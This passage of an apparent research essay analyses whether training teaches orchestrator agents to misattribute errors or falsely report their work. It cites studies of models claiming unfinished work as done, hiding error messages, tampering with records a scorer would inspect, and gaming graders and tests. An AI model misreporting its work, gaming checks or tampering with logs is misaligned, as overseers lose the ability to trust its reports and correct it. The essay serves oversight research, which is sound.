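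Agents were also seven percentage points less likely to defend their work with evidence when they had just built and checked it than when they had inherited it with saved records. This seems to conflict with the leniency towards fresh work that Khullar and colleagues found, but the questions were different. A model tends to approve its work when asked neutrally to rate it, and to apologise and make a change when accused. Accusations made with a manager's authority did more damage than those with other kinds of pressure.

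Mao and colleagues told two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check. Across four coding tools, the instruction reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9 to 13.2 percent. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that rejected all accusations would get a perfect score. The tests don't show whether the instruction also makes agents resist justified criticism.

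### What an overseer can infer

The value of a confession depends on how often innocent agents confess. Suppose an overseer thinks an agent is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and suppose that guilty agents confess 90 percent of the time when accused. If innocent ones confess as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, then

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{confession}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.41} \approx 0.69$$

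At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 3.5 percent, the result is 0.96. The 90 percent is invented, and the benchmark's accusations were unusually hard to refute, so neither result applies directly to a real investigation. But the same confession can be much stronger evidence from one model than from another. An overseer can make confessions more informative by asking what happened without first suggesting who was responsible.

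Accusations against other agents also vary in value. When a record was missing from Arslan's supply chain, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link 95 percent of the time, wherever the fault was, so its accusations were almost no help in locating it, even when they were right. A lack of alarms isn't good evidence that nothing went wrong either. In a sample of defective runs with six companies, the GPT agents raised an alarm at 17.1 percent of the links and the Claude agents at 12.5 percent. Some of the links came before the defect, but most of the agents that could have seen it probably reported nothing.

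The agents' most useful answers are about observations that the overseer can check. In the accountant's case, the overseer could ask the checker which pages it opened and compare the list with the log, whereas asking whether it was careful would produce another claim to evaluate. The overseer could also ask the orchestrator what it knew about the scans and what it told the reader, then check both answers against the trace. If the trace is missing or encrypted, the agents' answers are only leads, even if they all agree.

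## Whether outcome training teaches an orchestrator to misattribute errors

Training may lead an orchestrator to misattribute errors in two ways. If training credits the wrong decisions, the orchestrator may learn to trust the wrong subagents. It may also learn to give overseers false accounts of who made an error. Either can happen without the other, since an orchestrator can avoid a good subagent without saying anything false about it, or choose its subagents well and still misreport what they did.

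### Learning to trust the wrong subagent

Suppose an orchestrator attempts the accountant's task eight times. In four attempts it picks a cheap reader and leaves out the warning about poor scans, and one of these succeeds. In the other four it picks an expensive reader and includes the warning, and three succeed. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the advantages of the four attempts with the cheap reader add up to −2. Training therefore makes the orchestrator less likely to omit the warning, but also less likely to pick the cheap reader, even if the orchestrator's own mistake of omitting the warning explains the whole difference.

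*COLLATOR* (2026) trains an orchestrator on the reward for its whole plan and on comparisons of individual fields in the plan. These comparisons could separate the effect of the choice of reader from the effect of the instruction's wording.

Small differences between subagents can also have large effects. In the model set out in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026), the orchestrator gives each agent $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of receiving the next task. The expected benefit is

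$$\sum_i \pi_i \,(r_i - \lambda w_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's expected reward, $w_i$ is the cost of any misalignment, and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost counts. If the costs are equal, the best choice for a single round is to send every task to the agent with the highest expected reward. A reader that succeeds 80 percent of the time gets all the work, and one that succeeds 79 percent of the time gets none. Zhang describes the same pattern in orchestrators trained on a shared reward. If the favoured reader's early lead was luck, the orchestrator may never find out, because it no longer tries the other one. Choosing at random some of the time keeps the information coming in.

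An overseer can find such errors by giving both readers the same scans and instruction. False accounts are harder to detect, and the argument that training produces them has several steps.

### The argument for false accounts

The argument has five premises:

1. The reward depends on how the result looks to a grader, meaning the person or program that scores it.
2. The orchestrator's account of the run can affect the score.
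3. The grader can't cheaply check the account.
4. Blaming a subagent sometimes scores better than admitting an error.
5. Training reinforces whatever scores better.

If all five hold, an orchestrator can learn to blame subagents for its own errors without anyone intending it. Each holds in some kinds of training but not in others.

### Whether the grader reads the account

Many training tasks have an automatic test. A program that compares the accountant's total with an answer key gives the same reward whichever agent the orchestrator blames, so the argument that outcome training favours misattribution fails for these tasks. The training doesn't favour honesty either, because a false account in a successful run gets the same positive advantage as a true one. Smyth and colleagues point out that training can reinforce behaviour in this way without anyone having checked it.

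The argument is stronger when people or judge models score the work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare attempts and training favours the kind they prefer. If the people see everything that happened, their choices reveal how good each attempt really was. If they see only part of it, they judge by what they believe happened, and standard training maximises

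$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big]$$

where $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is how good the run $s$ looks to the person, on average, given what they can see of it.

In their main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation looks the same either way. After a failure, the person sees an error message if the agent shows it and an empty log if the agent hides it. An empty log could also mean the agent never tried. Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the person thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability $p$, the log looks worth $-6p$. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it whenever $p$ is below 5/6, although it is always worse for the user.

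Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the person overestimate its work. They also define overjustification, in which an agent corrects a person's low opinion at the expense of the work. An orchestrator would do this if it started a second, useless checker just to mention it in the report. They prove that if what the person sees depends only on what happened, and no policy that looks best is actually best, then any policy that looks best shows at least one of these faults compared with any policy that is best. A more suspicious grader may therefore lead the orchestrator to conceal less but do more unnecessary work for show.

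The proof doesn't cover an orchestrator that writes its own account of its results. Lang and colleagues assume that the agent can't directly influence what the person sees by describing its results, and they leave out cases such as an AI asset manager that falsely assures a client that the investments are growing. Smyth and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that such an account can sway a grader. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual when they aren't. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct.

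### Whether the grader can check it

Some claims are easy to check if the grader has the trace. For example, a program can count the page images the checker opened and compare the number with forty. Claims about causes are much harder to check, because confirming one can take many reruns, and judge models that only read the trace often pick the wrong step. An orchestrator's claims about who caused a failure are therefore among the least likely to be checked, even when a grader checks its claims about what each agent did.

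Without access to the reasoning trace, a reward model can fail to check even simple claims. In an example Halstead and Westover discuss, a user asks OpenAI's o3-mini to work through a procedure for finding a number's prime factors. The model can take a shortcut and then claim to have followed the procedure. A reward model without access to the reasoning would, other things being equal, rate this false claim above an honest admission of the shortcut.

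### Whether blame scores better than an admission

Halstead and Westover expect o3-mini to be penalized less for a wrong answer if it admits that it didn't try every factor. A false claim benefits the model only when the shortcut gives the same answer as the full procedure would have. Consistent with this, o3-mini lied more often about its reasoning when a comment in the prompt suggested that the number was prime, which made the shortcut more likely to be right.

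In the accountant's case, a false report of forty comparisons earns the most reward when all the rates are correct. Blame, by contrast, comes up when something has gone wrong and the grader already knows it or is about to be told, which is when an honest report compares best with a false one.

Blaming a subagent also doesn't move the penalty to that subagent. With a single outcome reward, the orchestrator gets the same score whoever it names, so a false account helps only if it raises the score itself. Suppose a grader gives a failed run $h$ if the orchestrator admits its error, $b$ if it blames a subagent and the grader believes it, and $p$ if the grader catches the lie. If the grader catches a share $c$ of lies, blame scores better when

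$$(1-c)\,b + c\,p > h$$

With invented scores of 0.5 for admission, 0.6 for successful blame and 0.2 for a lie that is caught, blame earns a higher average score than admission only if the grader catches fewer than a quarter of the lies. If the grader scores only the result, $b$, $h$ and $p$ are equal and blame gains nothing. A grader who gives partial credit for good management could produce a gap like the one in this example, because an orchestrator that "caught a subagent's mistake" looks more competent than one that admits it forgot to mention the scans.

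An orchestrator often looks best when it reports no error. Overstated success was the most common fault in Yang and colleagues' collection of challenged reports, and agents most often overstated how complete the work was. One agent raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. Such complaints probably understate how often subagents are falsely accused, but an orchestrator that learns to look good still has more reason to hide an error than to invent a culprit.

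### Whether training picks up the difference

Training can reinforce a false account only if the orchestrator sometimes produces one. If the orchestrator admits its error in all eight attempts in a group, the group offers no comparison between admitting the error and blaming a subagent. False accounts also have to score enough higher than honest ones for the difference to be detectable amid the variation caused by everything else in the run, and honesty training may counteract the effect.

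Smyth and colleagues describe how training can lead to false reports even when the grader is never fooled. If the training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, claiming to have finished earns the same reward as finishing, and the model may learn only to make the claim. The problem appears later, when a task is tedious and making the claim takes much less effort than doing the work.

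Blame could develop in the same way. If an orchestrator trains with weak subagents that cause nine failures out of ten, "the subagent made a mistake" is usually true. The orchestrator may keep giving that explanation after a developer swaps in better subagents, when it causes most of the remaining failures itself. This would combine both kinds of misattribution, since a habit that was accurate in training would produce false accounts in use.

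### Why retries favour accurate diagnosis

The strongest argument that outcome training doesn't teach misattribution applies when the orchestrator can try again after a failure. An orchestrator that finds the decisive error, which *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also aims to identify, can correct it and earn the reward, so training discourages blaming the wrong agent.

Suppose an orchestrator can change one thing before a retry. It identifies the real cause with probability $d$. A retry that corrects the real cause succeeds with probability $f$, and any other retry succeeds with probability $g$. Its chance of success is

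$$d f + (1-d)\, g$$

With $f = 0.8$ and $g = 0.1$, an orchestrator that guesses among three possible causes succeeds about 33 percent of the time, and one that diagnoses the cause with 90 percent accuracy succeeds 73 percent of the time. To do well, the orchestrator also has to recognise its own errors. If the accountant's orchestrator left out the warning about the scans and only tells the text-only reader to be more careful, the reader will copy the same 15 percent again.

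The advantage shrinks when retries can succeed without a diagnosis. An orchestrator may rerun the whole task with stronger subagents, which makes $g$ nearly as high as $f$. If it has sent an email it can't take back, it can't retry at all.

More importantly, the reward favours an accurate diagnosis only when the orchestrator acts on it. The accountant's orchestrator could realise that it chose the wrong reader, switch to one that sees the page images, produce the right bill, and then tell the accountant that the first reader was careless. Grading the bill against an answer key would give this run the same reward as one in which the orchestrator explained the error honestly.

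The change an orchestrator makes before a retry is better evidence of its diagnosis than the explanation it gives afterwards, because a wrong change would have lost it the reward. If it says that a subagent made a mistake but rewrites its own instruction, the overseer should ask what was wrong with the instruction. To do this, the overseer needs a readable record of both versions.

### The nearest evidence

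Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that trains an orchestrator and then measures whom it blames, though one may exist. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), for example, trains only the orchestrator and rewards it for good results, low cost and well-formed plans, but not for correctly identifying who made an error. The closest evidence comes from single models.

OpenAI's o3 sometimes made false claims about what it had done, including that it had finished tasks it hadn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models can learn during reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. This supports most of the argument, and OpenAI is in a good position to know because it trained the model. But the card reports no experiment that varies the grader while holding the rest of the training fixed, and it only concerns claims about the model's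 own work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide a more direct test of how beliefs about a grader affect honesty. They worked with versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The method has three steps:

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.
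2. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

An earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 24 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Without any invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that had learned the grader rewards completion.

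Across 14 other coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their response to conflicts between users, leaders and European law changed much less, which makes it less likely that the later models had simply become more responsive to any document. In separate work, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

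These results support the premise that training can make honesty depend on what earns reward. They don't show that models learn to blame others, because no subagents were involved and the models had to choose between a promise and a task. They also don't describe the released o3, which had further training. Encouragingly, even the late version mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The risk is greatest where a model expects no such grader. OpenAI reports that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during this kind of training in o3 and newer models. It warns that a model might misbehave in use if it wrongly concludes that nobody is monitoring it.

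*why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, finds a similar sensitivity in DeepSeek v4 Pro. The model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success all influenced whether it passed off unfinished work as finished. In one test, it had to speed up a chart to under 150 milliseconds without changing how the chart looked, or leave its work as a draft if it couldn't. In one run it reached 143 milliseconds, but only 7.7 percent of the output still matched. It noted that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, marked the work as ready, and didn't mention the damage in its description of the change. Such cases occurred in only 2 of 77 runs.

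In other tests in the same post, models often misreported their work without any sign of planning to. Before a misleading report, they typically wrote in their reasoning only that it was time to summarise. Training could therefore produce false accounts without anything an overseer would recognise as a decision to deceive.

### Graders that see the trace

A grader that sees the trace can check each claim against the recorded events. If it had penalised the accountant's checker for claiming forty comparisons after opening only ten pages, the false report would have scored worse than an honest one. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents, as long as training didn't optimise too heavily against the monitor.

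Models that expect a grader to read the trace may try to change it. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which agents in a security test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records and experimented with tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A grader therefore needs a log that the agents can't write to.

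Written reasoning can also leave out important information. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations showed signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

A training method can try to account for what the grader can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simple simulations, using a method that was given the simulated person's beliefs about hidden events. It found the best policy in three of them, while standard training found it in none. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to rule out hiding errors. Real graders' beliefs are much harder to specify, so this is still a proof of concept.

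### Rewards for individual steps

A grader can see the whole trace and still give it only one score. Rewarding individual steps would let training penalise the orchestrator's vague instruction without penalising the reader subagent for copying faithfully. Step-level rewards mainly address the problem of trusting the wrong subagent. Methods such as C3 have improved task accuracy, but assigning credit for an instruction more accurately doesn't by itself reward the orchestrator for describing that instruction honestly.

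Agents can also learn to game each added reward. Zhang's survey lists agents that make redundant tool calls or fabricate successful ones when tool use earns reward, and agents that pad their messages when a judge scores them. If the accountant's checker earned a point for each of the forty rates it reported as checked, it would have an incentive to lie about every one, instead of a single incentive to lie. The point would have to depend on a log showing that the checker opened the page, and even that wouldn't show that it had compared the page with the rate.

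Another risk, Zhang warns, is that a judge model and an agent from the same model family can drift together until the judge's score carries little information. A method called CriticLean reduces this risk by training its critic against the proof checker Lean, whose verdict doesn't depend on another model's preferences. Few delegated tasks have an equally firm standard for deciding who was at fault.

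### Rewarding honest reports separately

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by rewarding honesty directly. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The table shows how often each model responded deceptively, according to OpenAI.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
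| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The models differ in many other ways, so the new rewards may not explain the whole improvement. The tests also resemble the training tasks. In OverclaimBench, where the work was possible but tedious, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading accounts of 93.6 percent of the reviews they left incomplete. Learning to admit that a task is impossible apparently doesn't guarantee that a model will admit it stopped early.

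*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has since developed, called confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a report that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned for the answer, even if it cheated. An orchestrator trained this way would have no need to protect its score by blaming a subagent in its confession.

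The judge that scores confessions can also make mistakes, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so cheating gets more reward on average. Denying the cheating in the confession may also fool the judge half the time. But the model can instead point to the exact line where it cheated, and if the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, confessing honestly gets more reward than denying it.

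One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to put false word counts after them. The judge became worse at noticing failures in the main answers during training. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made the model more likely to identify the instruction it had broken. The exception was a test in which the model deliberately performed badly, where it often admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

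Admissions can be false too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. An orchestrator that confesses to a subagent's error misleads the overseer as much as one that blames its own error on a subagent, so the judge has to penalise unsupported admissions as well as unsupported denials.

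Penalties based on self-reports can also take reward away from good work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares two detectors of cheating in code, one trained on what the model did and the other based on its self-reports, and uses each to reduce the reward during training. The self-report detector came to give honest, successful attempts an average cheating score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 for the other. Confessions avoid this problem because they don't change the reward for the main answer.

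*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model behaves. In confession training, the same weights produce both the work and the report, so honesty training could in theory affect performance.

These methods were designed for a model reporting on itself, and delegation limits what an orchestrator can report. The accountant's orchestrator could confess that it had left out the warning about the scans, and a judge could confirm this by comparing two messages. It couldn't confess that the checker had skipped thirty pages, because it didn't know. Barak and colleagues also find that models are more likely to give a wrong confession when they are confused than when they have misbehaved on purpose, and an orchestrator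 trying to explain a failure across several hidden contexts will often be confused. Each subagent would need to send its own confession straight to the overseer, since an orchestrator that summarised the confessions could leave out an important admission.
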